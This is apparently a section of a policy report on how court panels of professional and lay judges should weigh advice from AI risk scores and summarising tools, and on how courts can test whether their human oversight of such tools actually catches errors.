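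The advice would also take a different form in England. The Dane County judge received a printout that plainly came from a tool, whereas an English bench usually sees a score only through a probation officer's report. The magistrates may trust the officer more than they would trust a printout, with good reason, since she has met the defendant. The 1975 finding about prosecutors also suggests that advice from a person in the courtroom can have a strong influence. But if the score shaped the officer's view, the magistrates could be following the tool without realising it, and a study that counted only how often they mention the score would miss this.

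## How a panel should deliberate when a tool has given advice

Suppose a Crown Court judge and two magistrates are hearing an appeal against a prison sentence. The pre-sentence report rates the defendant's likelihood of reoffending as high, largely because of his risk score. The judge read the report the night before and found it convincing. When the three retire to discuss the case, she says prison looks right to her. One magistrate had been leaning towards a community order, but he has heard five appeals and she has heard hundreds, so he agrees. The second magistrate now faces two people who have made up their minds, and agrees too.

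In double deference, the professional judge adopts the tool's estimate and the lay magistrates defer to the judge. All three votes then depend on one score, even though the magistrates may distrust risk scores or not know that the report used one. Both kinds of deference are understandable, because a statistical estimate and an experienced judge's opinion each deserve some weight. But the magistrates treat the judge's opinion as a separate reason for prison, when it mostly repeats the report they have already read.

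Nobody appears to have measured how often a tool's advice sways the professional judge and, through the judge, the lay judges. Lay judges seldom disagree with professionals, so they are likely to follow a judge who has been swayed. It is less certain that the advice will sway the judge, since it changed only about six in 100 of the Dane County judge's bail decisions. The danger is probably greater with a summary that only the judge can check against the file.

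### Three votes or one

A panel can lose the accuracy it gains from combining independent judgments. Suppose three members must answer a question with a right answer, such as whether a defendant will come back to court if released. Each member is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

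A tool that is right 75% of the time is more accurate than any one of the three members, so a member sitting alone would do well to follow it. But if all three follow it, the panel is right only 75% of the time.

| How the panel decides | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| All three members decide independently | 78.4% |
| One member follows the tool and the other two decide independently | 80.5% |
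| Two or three members follow the tool | 75% |
| All three vote independently, and the tool settles any 2–1 split | 81.6% |

In the second row, the judge follows the tool and the magistrates make up their own minds. This improves the panel because the tool is more accurate than the judge. The panel is right when both magistrates are right (49%), or when only one of them is right and the tool is too (42% × 75% = 31.5%). The panel does worse if a magistrate follows the judge, because the tool's advice then determines two of the three votes and the third member's opinion no longer matters.

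An English court could not adopt the rule in the last row, because the tool would determine the outcome of every split case. But the row shows that advice is most useful to a panel whose members have already formed their own opinions.

These figures assume that the members are equally accurate, that their mistakes are independent of each other's and the tool's, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that discussion changes nobody's accuracy. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. One witness can mislead all three members, and the tool may use facts that they also rely on. If the members share a single opinion in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right only about 75% of the time, no better than the tool.

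Following the tool would be the better policy if the tool were right more than 78.4% of the time, or if each member were right less than about 67% of the time. If members are right 65% of the time, for example, the majority is right only 71.8% of the time. A court rarely knows any of these numbers, and sentencing decisions usually have no right answer against which to measure accuracy.

### What groups did with COMPAS

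Groups in an online experiment agreed with an algorithm more often than individuals did. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 Americans through a website for paid tasks. Participants read short profiles of Florida defendants alongside predictions from COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. 93 participants worked alone, and the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone agreed. Each individual or group decided six cases after a practice round with feedback.

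| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions for Black defendants | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Correct predictions for white defendants | About 62% | 58.7% |

Groups rejected good advice less often and accepted bad advice more often. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right about only 57% of the defendants in the pool of cases, so deferring to it could not have helped anyone much.

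In the chat logs, some groups started from the prediction, and some members cited it to support what they already thought. When members could not agree, some used it to settle the matter, as in "should we go with the machine?" The experiment's rules made this more likely, because a group could not move on until it was unanimous. Three magistrates can decide by majority, so they have less need of a tiebreaker. Two magistrates who disagree may be more tempted to use the prediction this way, since otherwise another bench has to rehear the case.

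The experiment had no groups without advice, so influence may not explain all of the extra agreement. Groups might have given more predictable answers anyway. The comparison was also not fully random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been due to join a group that never formed.

The result on race is encouraging but tentative. The gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was 14 points for individuals and 1.8 points for groups. However, the study's other two main measures of fair decisions showed no difference, and the result on accuracy would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing three measures.

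Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had judged earlier cases similarly with groups whose members had judged them differently. The more varied groups relied less on COMPAS but were no more accurate or fair. A mixed panel may likewise rely less on a tool without reaching better decisions.

### Adding a devil's advocate

If groups agree too easily, someone could be assigned to disagree. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave this role to a chatbot in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They formed 120 groups from 350 online participants. Each member made a private prediction about a defendant, then saw an AI prediction. The group discussed the members' predictions and the AI's, then decided by majority.

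The researchers had deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. Its predictions were correct for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of the excluded group. The chatbot, which used the older model GPT-3.5, challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. It either asked a few questions at the start or argued throughout.

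Only the version that argued against the AI throughout produced a significant gain in accuracy, of 0.135 standard deviations. The uncertainty range was almost zero to 0.27, and with four versions to compare, one result like this could be due to chance. No version significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice, although reducing it was the main reason for having a devil's advocate.

Members of groups with the most useful version of the chatbot gave their own performance the lowest average rating of any condition. They also found their teammates' comments less useful than members of groups without a chatbot did. A court that chose its procedure by asking lay members how well the discussion had gone might therefore drop the better method. Participants also grew tired of a chatbot that repeated itself, and one suggested, "Let the devil dance by its own".

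This evidence is too weak to justify a second chatbot in the deliberation room, especially as somebody would have to check its claims. Before relying on a score, a panel could instead ask what would make it wrong about this defendant. Chiang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who played devil's advocate were less persuasive than people who really disagreed, so it is more important to make sure that a member with real doubts voices them.

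An AI could go further than advising and take part as a full member, though no court rule in this field would let a tool vote. *Competent but Rigid* (2023) examined this with English teachers who ranked student essays alongside an AI of equal standing. According to the 2024 experiment's review of earlier work, participants still gave the AI a secondary role because it could do little in the group's discussion. So groups don't always defer to a machine, and people with expertise in the task may find it easier to resist one.

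### Child-protection teams with a risk score

Professional teams in Colorado appear to have made good use of an algorithm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in one county's child-protection service, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigated about 30%.

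The researchers randomly chose which households would have a score available. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the service would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with the service and did not include the new allegation. The team first heard the full allegation read aloud. Then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score, and the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision.

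Children whose teams could see the score went on to have fewer of the hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment. A combined index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, but that result alone was less certain.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated about as many families as before and did not favour children with high scores. But investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated when the score was available, compared with 6% when it wasn't. With the score, the teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes somewhat more often in their notes. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing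 together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

The result on hospital visits calls for caution because the researchers had listed the types of visit in advance but not how they would combine them. The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again. It had no social workers deciding alone and no teams that saw the score before the allegation, so it can't show whether the group or the order of discussion helped. Larger teams seemed to treat some groups of children more equally when they had the score, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random.

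The social workers knew what the score left out and had that information in front of them. The online groups in the COMPAS experiment had a profile of eight facts and only their own guesses to weigh against the tool's advice. A panel that has heard witnesses and questioned the defendant is more like the social workers. Deferring to the tool is a greater concern for a bench that decides on a thin set of papers, because its position is closer to that of the online groups.

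### Past sentences in the deliberation room

Mixed panels in Japan can already consult a database of past sentences, though it is not an AI tool. When the lay judge system began in 2009, officials at Japan's top court said judges should not hesitate to show such material if they stressed that it was for reference and not binding.

The database gives lay judges an idea of the usual range and limits how far a persuasive presiding judge can misdescribe normal practice. Weber argues in *The New Japanese Jury System* that fears of professional judges pressing their views on lay people have obscured another purpose of the system, which is to keep verdicts and sentences consistent and predictable. A database clearly serves that purpose.

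Showing a panel the range of past sentences can narrow the discussion before it starts. A lay judge who would have suggested 12 years may say nothing after seeing that most sentences fall between six and nine. Even if she is told that the range is only a reference, she may not know what would justify going outside it. Since lay judges began sitting in Japan in 2009, sentencing patterns have changed for only a few offences, mainly sex crimes. The database of past sentences may be one reason, but lay judges may also simply agree with most of those sentences.

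Whoever enters the search terms can strongly influence which past cases the panel sees. Suppose an exhausted man has killed the wife he was nursing. A search for killings within the family could return cases of men who murdered their wives out of jealousy, while a search for killings by carers would probably return fewer cases and shorter sentences. If the presiding judge chooses the terms and shows only the result, the lay judges defer to her choice without seeing it. The panel should see the results of at least two reasonable searches, and the parties should know which terms it used.

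Taiwan has a sentencing information system with a similar purpose. According to Wen's *The judicial practice of citizen judge system*, a sentence there needs a majority of the nine members, including at least one professional and one lay judge. Wen is the judge in charge of the law on lay judges at the Judicial Yuan, which administers Taiwan's courts. She reports that lay judges ask more than professionals do about defendants' lives, their dealings with the victim and their reasons for the crime, which a database may record badly or not at all. She helps to run the lay judge system and describes it favourably, but this observation is plausible.

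In 2023, lawyers' and reform groups in Taiwan objected to a different tool, the planned AI system for drafting judgments. The Taipei Times reported that they wanted to know what period the training documents came from and how a contractor had built the database. They asked for lawyers and prosecutors to have access to the database, and feared that judges who used the tool would overlook people's circumstances and cultural background. The same questions apply to a sentencing database. If most of its cases predate 2023, when lay judges began to sit, it will mostly show them how professional judges sentenced without them.

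### Who sees the output, and when

A panel that receives advice has five choices to make about its procedure, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Choice | Basis for deciding |
|---|---|
| Who sees the output | Inference; the group studies above did not compare shared with restricted access |
| Whether members form a private view first | Indirect evidence from people deciding alone; the group studies above did not compare the two orders |
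| Who speaks first | Inference |
| Whether the tool stays silent when uncertain | Legal analysis; the effect on decisions is unknown |
| What the panel records | Inference, though the Colorado notes show that a short record is practical |

Everyone on the panel should get the tool's output at the same time. Lay members can't question a score they haven't seen, and they are more likely to follow the presiding judge if they think she knows something they don't. The calculation above seems to favour giving the output only to her, since a panel with one follower did better than a panel with none, but that works only if the lay members don't follow her.

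The panel should see the tool's score only after each member has formed a private view. At a bail hearing, each magistrate could write "release" or "custody" on a slip of paper with the main reason, and the legal adviser could then hand out the score. The adviser has no vote, so she is well placed to hold the score until then. Members would remain free to change their minds, but the slips make it harder for them to forget, once the judge has spoken, that they first thought otherwise.

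Research on individuals offers some support for this. Chiang and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the procedure forced them to think about it. Asking for a decision before showing the advice is one way to do that. The 2024 experiment used private predictions in every group, including those without a devil's advocate, so it can't show whether the predictions helped.

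Writing down a private view before seeing the score also has a drawback. A member who has written "custody" on her slip may defend it out of pride and dismiss a score that should have changed her mind. This matters more when the tool is good. Members should therefore keep their slips private, so that nobody loses face by changing position.

Pre-sentence reports make it harder for the bench to consider a case before seeing the tool's score, because the probation officer's opinion and the score may be in the same paragraph. The probation service could put the score on a separate last page. The bench would still read an opinion that the score had influenced, but it could consider the facts of the offence and the defendant's life before seeing the score itself.

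### Who speaks first

In the COMPAS experiment, the first message in every chatroom was the machine's prediction, and many groups unsurprisingly began by discussing it. A court can easily avoid this by waiting to discuss the score until members have explained their own views.

The lay members should speak before the professional judge, and the least experienced of them should go first. In the appeal at the start of this section, the first magistrate would then have argued for a community order before he knew what the judge thought. The judge might still have persuaded him, but she would have had to answer his reasons. On a bench of three magistrates, the presiding magistrate can speak last for the same reason.

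German law already requires lay judges to vote before the professionals, with the presiding judge last. This helps less than it seems to, because the vote comes after the discussion, and by then the presiding judge may have swayed the lay judges by spending half an hour explaining why the defendant is dangerous.

The main objection to having lay members speak first is that they may get the law wrong and then feel committed to the mistake. The judge can prevent most of this by explaining the legal test before anyone gives an opinion. For instance, she might tell the panel what it must find before it can impose prison, without saying whether she thinks the test is met. The line between explaining the test and giving an opinion isn't always clear, and her tone may reveal her view.

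Plogstedt, a judge in Florida, goes further and proposes that Japan's lay judges deliberate and vote separately from the professionals. This would prevent the second step of double deference. But it would also deprive lay judges of help when they misunderstand a score, and a confident lay judge could dominate the others as a professional might. Having panel members form their first views separately and then discuss them together would keep more of the benefits of a mixed panel.

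### When the tool is uncertain

A tool could also withhold its advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares this design, called selective abstention, with selective friction, in which the user always sees the prediction but an uncertain one comes with a yellow warning flag. The paper measures uncertainty by how close the predicted probability is to 50%. A court might, for example, withhold or flag every prediction between 40% and 60%.

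The three-member panel illustrates the case for a tool withholding advice when it is uncertain. If the tool is right only 55% of the time in such cases and the members' own accuracy holds up, the panel is still right 78.4% of the time when its members decide independently, but only 55% of the time if they follow the tool. Members are also most likely to split and look for a tiebreaker in close cases. But people may find these cases harder too, so their advantage over the tool could be much smaller.

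Sargeant and colleagues prefer flagging uncertain predictions to withholding them, mainly for legal reasons. Tools often make less certain predictions about groups that are under-represented in their data. If the tool withheld those predictions, people from these groups would more often get a decision made without its help. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010. Predictions about these groups would also be flagged more often, but the decision-maker would still have them, which makes flagging easier to justify. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether flags improve decisions, and that people often misread information about uncertainty.

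A probability near 50% doesn't always mean that the estimate is unreliable. If half of all defendants with a certain score reoffend, then 50% is accurate. An estimate of 20% can be much less reliable if the data contained hardly anyone like the defendant, but a rule that flags only estimates near 50% would miss it. A useful warning would distinguish between "about half of people with this score reoffend", which describes the risk, and "we have data on only 12 people like him", which is a reason not to rely on the number.

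For lay members, a specific warning of this kind is probably better than showing nothing, provided they see it after forming their own views. Showing nothing still gives the bench information, because members who know the tool withholds scores between 40% and 60% can work out roughly what the missing score was, and experienced members will do so faster than new ones.

### What to record when members disagree with the tool

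The panel needs to record only what output it saw, whether it agreed, and the main reason. For the carer who missed two court dates, the magistrates might write: "The score counts both dates. We accept her explanation for them."

The panel should also give a reason when it agrees with the tool. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the easier choice late in the day with cases still to hear. The Colorado teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they had one, even though they had many reports to get through in their meetings. That suggests the work is manageable, although each of those teams had someone taking notes.

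The court should keep the output as the panel saw it, because a later version of the tool may produce a different one. The Taiwanese groups similarly worried that the drafting system might not accurately record changes to the text it had generated.

Whether to publish how each judge voted is a harder question. The written reasons may not mention an outvoted lay judge's objection, even if she was the only person to notice that the tool was wrong. Publishing her vote would reveal her objection, but it might make the next lay judge less willing to object, and Japanese lay judges are legally required to keep deliberations secret. As a compromise, where the law allows it, the court could collect the private slips unsigned and combine them over many cases before anyone reads them. Otherwise, on a panel of three, it would be easy to guess who had written what.

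## How a court can test whether its oversight works

Most rules on AI in court rely on a person to check the tool, and Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks they rely too much on that check. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and found that they were based on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. The research he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't. A right to override an algorithm is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong, and Green doubts that requiring "meaningful" oversight solves the problem.

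Green's more serious criticism is that the requirement makes bad tools acceptable. A ministry might hesitate to buy a tool that makes mistakes, but be reassured that a person will have the last word. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame. For example, magistrates who approved a four-page summary of a 540-page bundle would have to answer for a fact it left out, while the ministry and the supplier could point to the magistrates' approval.

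One reply is that some designs for oversight work better than others, and that a court can measure the difference. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes two experiments that support this. In one, 24 Chinese lawyers checked contracts more accurately when an AI tool showed a confidence level for its output and compared the text with a template. In the other, with 206 American law students, AI highlighting cut the time for a task by 30% with no loss of quality, while AI summaries made no difference. Neither experiment involved judges or lay people.

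Green accepts that design and training may help, and he wants governments to test oversight by experiment before they adopt a tool. The disagreement is therefore about the burden of proof. Green thinks a court shouldn't use a tool until it can show that its magistrates catch the tool's errors.

### Why the override rate reveals so little

A court can most easily measure how often it overrides the tool. Suppose a tool recommends either release or custody in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Two courts each override 100 recommendations.

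| | Tool alone | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Total wrong decisions | 100 | 60 | 180 |

Both courts override 10% of the tool's recommendations, but court A makes 40 fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone, and court B makes 80 more. Court B does no better than if it had chosen its overrides at random, since about ten of the 100 recommendations it overrode were wrong, and a random 100 would include about as many.

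When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overriding a wrong recommendation removes a mistake and overriding a right one adds a mistake. Overrides therefore help only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. If a tool makes 100 wrong recommendations and the court overrides *n* recommendations, of which *c* were wrong, the court ends up with 100 + *n* − 2*c* wrong decisions. The override rate shows how often the court overrode the tool, but not how many of the overridden recommendations were wrong.

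A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake, because court B would meet it as easily as court A. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the magistrates may have stopped checking or the supplier may have improved the tool.

### What the published evaluations measured

English courts have little published research to help them find out which of the two courts they resemble. Sargeant concluded in July 2026 that AI was spreading through the justice system in England and Wales faster than independent evidence about its effects. She counted 45 tools across the UK, 27 of them live. Only seven of the 45 had a public evaluation, and 22 of the live tools had none. None of the seven evaluations tested whether human oversight works. The government carried out three of them on its own tools, academics carried out three, and the tool's supplier commissioned the other.

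Some organisations may have run tests they haven't published. The review also concentrates on civil, family and administrative justice, so it is a better guide to magistrates' family work than to their criminal work.

The Home Office evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews didn't test whether caseworkers would notice errors in the summaries. Specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the asylum seekers, but it meant the caseworkers never saw those errors. Caseworkers with a summary got through the interview transcript 23 minutes faster on average. Those interviewed didn't think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them.

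An academic evaluation of AI-drafted witness statements at Hertfordshire police found that checking and correcting the drafts used up any time the tool saved. Officers were evidently finding errors, but the time they spent doesn't show how many they missed. In a government trial of Copilot outside the justice system, 22% of the staff who responded had noticed invented content in its output and 43% had not. The survey doesn't show how much invented content staff missed either, because those who never checked the output would have reported none.

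### Planting errors in closed files

A court can count the errors its magistrates miss only if someone knows where the errors are, so it could plant them. It could take a closed family case, remove the names, have the tool summarise the bundle and then alter the summary. It might change a referral to an alcohol course into a completed course, or delete a mention of a weekend with the father. Magistrates would then prepare the case as they would for a hearing. An invented training case would also work. Planted errors must never go into a live case, because a child could lose weekends with her father if nobody caught one.

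Suppose ten magistrates each read five summaries, each with one planted error, and together catch 35 of the 50 errors, or 70%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 13 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 57% and 83%. The margin is wider if some magistrates are much more careful than others. If the group caught 40 out of 50 after a training day, the court couldn't be confident that the training had helped, because the margin of error on the ten-point difference is about 17 points.

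The average can also hide the most useful result, which is the kind of error the magistrates tend to miss. If 20 of the 50 errors were omissions, the magistrates might have caught 8 of those (40%) and 27 of the other 30 (90%). More training in spotting false statements would then do little good, and checking the summary against the parents' own lists of key facts would help more.

The exercise also needs some unaltered summaries, because a magistrate who queried every sentence would catch every error but never finish the papers. A comparison group should read the 540-page bundle without a summary, since people miss things in the full papers too. A 70% catch rate would look quite good if that group had overlooked half of the same facts.

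The main weakness of testing with planted errors is that people look harder when they know they are being tested. The result is therefore closer to the best a bench can do than to what it does on a busy afternoon. A good result shows only that oversight could work, although a poor one is strong evidence that it isn't working.

The Ministry of Justice plans to try its Crown Court assistants in "highly controlled environments" before judges and lawyers use them on cases, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. Those trials would be a good place to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked for the evaluations to be published.

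### Randomising which cases come with advice

Planted errors test whether people notice mistakes, but not whether real decisions improve. To test that, a court can randomly choose which cases come with the tool's advice, as Dane County did in the bail experiment that found no measurable improvement. The bench still decides every case, so a court can use this method even where the law requires a human decision.

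Ben-Michael and colleagues set out the conditions for a fair comparison. The tool has to produce a recommendation in every case, even when the bench doesn't see it. The advice must also affect the defendant only through the court's decision. If magistrates told a defendant that the tool had predicted he would abscond, he might return to court just to prove it wrong, and the comparison would credit the advice for his return.

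This condition is hard to meet for a court that wants to be open about its tools. If defendants learn about the score only when the bench has seen it, the two groups differ in more than whether the bench saw the score. The court could solve this by giving every defendant's lawyer the score and the facts behind it, and randomising only whether the bench sees them. The lawyers would have to agree not to mention the score at hearings where the bench hasn't seen it, but they could still correct a wrong fact.

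A single magistrates' court is usually too small for such a trial. Suppose 20% of defendants miss court, and the tool's supporters hope to reduce this to 18%. The trial would need about 6,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Dane County analyses had fewer than 2,000 cases in total, and even their estimate of a six-point rise in agreement with the tool has a margin of error of about four points either way. Courts would need to pool their cases. They would also have to compare how many people each group of benches kept in custody, because a bench can reduce missed court dates by locking up more defendants.

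While a court doesn't know whether the advice helps or harms defendants, a randomized trial treats them no worse than using the advice in every case, and it may show which is true. If the court already knew, people would be right to object to a lottery.

### Why bail has a measurable outcome and a just sentence does not

Bail decisions suit a randomized trial because they depend largely on predicting whether a defendant will return to court, and the court can see whether those it releases do. One missed date doesn't prove that the bench was wrong, and nobody can see what people in custody would have done if released. But if a court randomly assigns thousands of cases to be decided with or without the AI tool's advice, it can compare the mistakes made in each group.

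Sentencing has no outcome that shows whether the decision was right. Suppose one bench would give a persistent shop thief a community order and another would send him to prison for eight weeks. If he gets the community order and steals again during it, it may still have been the right sentence, because the court also had to consider how serious the theft was and what punishment he deserved. Five years in prison would have prevented more thefts but been plainly unjust. An experiment could measure whether a tool's advice changed reoffending, but a fall in reoffending wouldn't show that the sentences had become fairer.

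Sargeant points out that legal data rarely contain a "ground truth", a known right answer to compare a decision with. The table of overrides therefore applies to bail decisions and to the accuracy of summaries, but not to most sentencing decisions. For sentencing, a court can test narrower things, such as whether the bench had the facts right, gave similar offenders similar sentences, and gave sound reasons.

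### Comparing outcomes by group

A tool can work well on average and badly for some people. Sargeant describes a study of an Australian tool that directs requests for free legal help to the right team. The researchers scored the tool from 0 to 1, combining how many of its labels were correct with how many relevant requests it found. It scored 0.67 overall but only 0.54 for older people. For requests about employees and volunteers, it scored 0.91 overall and 0.57 for older people. Sargeant found no UK study that reported performance by group in this way.

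Courts should break down the bench's decisions by group, as well as the tool's errors. Suppose a tool recommends custody for 300 white defendants and 60 Black defendants, and the magistrates release 90 of the white defendants (30%) and 12 of the Black defendants (20%). The ten-point gap may reflect a harsher standard for Black defendants, but its margin of error is about 11 points, so it could also be chance. The court should keep recording these decisions and pool its figures with those of other courts.

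If the gap persists, the figures won't show why. The two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded, or the magistrates may find some defendants' explanations easier to believe. If the Black defendants they released came back to court more often than the white defendants they released, the magistrates may have been demanding stronger reasons from Black defendants before releasing them. This comparison is only a clue, because the two groups may have had different mixes of high-risk and low-risk defendants to begin with.

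For sentences, the court can make the same comparison among offenders with similar offences and records. But it will have to read the files to tell whether any difference comes from bias or a good legal reason.

### Auditing the reasons for and against the tool

An audit examines the reasons the bench recorded for a sample of its decisions. The sample should include equal numbers of cases in which the bench followed the tool and cases in which it didn't. Auditors who read only the overrides will miss the wrong recommendations that everybody on the bench accepted.

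A magistrate and a legal adviser from another court could read 40 cases of each kind. They shouldn't know how the cases turned out, because a decision to release a defendant looks foolish to anyone who knows he absconded. For each override, they would ask which fact persuaded the bench, whether the file supports it, and whether the tool had already taken it into account. "The score ignores his new job, which his employer confirmed" is a good reason if the tool has no information about employment. "He seemed genuine" might be true, but they should check whether the bench writes it mostly about defendants of one background.

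When the bench agreed with the tool, the auditors would look for a reason that doesn't depend on the score. If 30 of the 40 entries only repeat that the defendant is high risk, the magistrates probably aren't adding much.

An audit is cheap enough for a single court to run, and it works for sentencing as well as bail decisions. But the written reasons may not be the real ones, particularly if an AI tool drafted them, and their quality is not a reliable guide to whether the decision was right. The auditors may also share the bench's assumptions, so at least one of them should come from outside the magistracy.

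### Training and time for lay magistrates

Rutherford gives figures of ten days' preparatory training and at least 13 sitting days a year, which leave lay magistrates little time to learn about AI tools. Nobody has established how much training a lay magistrate needs to oversee such a tool. Courts could reasonably start with half a day of training before a magistrate first uses a tool and a shorter refresher each year. In both, magistrates would practise finding errors planted in summaries and scores.

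Half a day of training for each of about 15,000 magistrates comes to 7,500 days, which is the minimum annual sitting time of almost 580 of them. A court can reduce this time by training only the magistrates who will see a tool's output, but it should count the training time before claiming that the tool saves time.

Help after the first training session probably matters too. Sargeant reports an American pilot in which 91 legal aid workers tried generative AI. Those who also had tailored training, weekly examples and someone to ask reported better results on most measures than those who only had the tools. The pilot didn't measure whether they caught more errors. A magistrate who sits once a month may need more of this help, since she could easily forget between sittings what the tool gets wrong.

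Lay judges in Japan and Taiwan serve for a single trial, so spending half a day on one tool would be hard to justify. The court could test the procedure on volunteers in mock trials, then give the actual lay judges a 20-minute exercise.

The court shouldn't use the planted-error exercise to test individual magistrates. A score of seven errors caught out of ten has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the court can't reliably tell a careful magistrate from a lucky one. Volunteers may also leave if they feel they are being graded. The court should use the results to change the tool, the papers or the timetable.

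Training won't help if there is no time to check. Green made this point about people who review banned Gmail accounts, who he said had tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). If a bench has ten pre-sentence reports in a day and needs four minutes to question the score in each, the checks will take 40 minutes, and the court may have to list nine cases instead of ten.

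Managers will be tempted to fill the time that AI saves with more work. Some social workers in a study that Sargeant cites found that their managers expected longer, more detailed assessments once AI transcription had saved time. Before introducing an AI tool, a court should therefore set the time allowed for checking its output, including time for the legal adviser, who will probably do much of the checking.

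### Results that should make a court withdraw a tool

Before a court adopts a tool, it should decide what results would lead it to withdraw the tool. Once staff depend on the tool and the ministry has announced the savings, any bad result will seem to need further study before the court can act on it.

The clearest reason to stop using an AI tool is a trial of the tool in which benches make more mistakes with its advice than without it. If there is no difference, the court does not have to stop, but whoever wants to keep the tool should have to show some other benefit, such as shorter hearings or lower costs.

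A court should also withdraw a tool if people keep missing errors that could change a decision, even after better training and a better layout. Suppose it requires magistrates to catch at least 80% of such errors. If they catch 35 out of 50 in a test, the result is inconclusive, because their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If they catch 140 out of 200, the plausible range is about 64% to 76%, which is below the target, so the tool fails. The right threshold depends on how often the tool makes serious errors, how much harm they do and how well magistrates manage without it.

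A court also has good reason to stop using a tool if there is a lasting difference between groups that it can't explain or correct, if the supplier refuses to let anyone test the tool, or if nobody in the courtroom can check the tool's output against its sources. In the last case the court doesn't need a test, because the oversight is only nominal. Green warns about this situation.

The court should repeat the planted-error exercise every year and after each major model update, using new errors because magistrates will remember the old ones. Sargeant points out that suppliers often update their models with little notice, and that a new version can do better on some tasks and worse on others. People may also check less after a year without finding an error. Sargeant favours quick, repeated tests for low-stakes internal tools, but wants independent evaluation in advance where AI directly affects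 someone's rights or the outcome of a case.

Some errors require action before the next test. If a summary invents a previous conviction and a defendant goes to prison partly because of it, the court should suspend the tool for that task the same day. Somebody independent of the department that bought the tool should then decide whether to reinstate it. The court also needs a list of every case in which a bench used the tool, so it can check earlier summaries for the same error and tell the people affected while they still have time to appeal.
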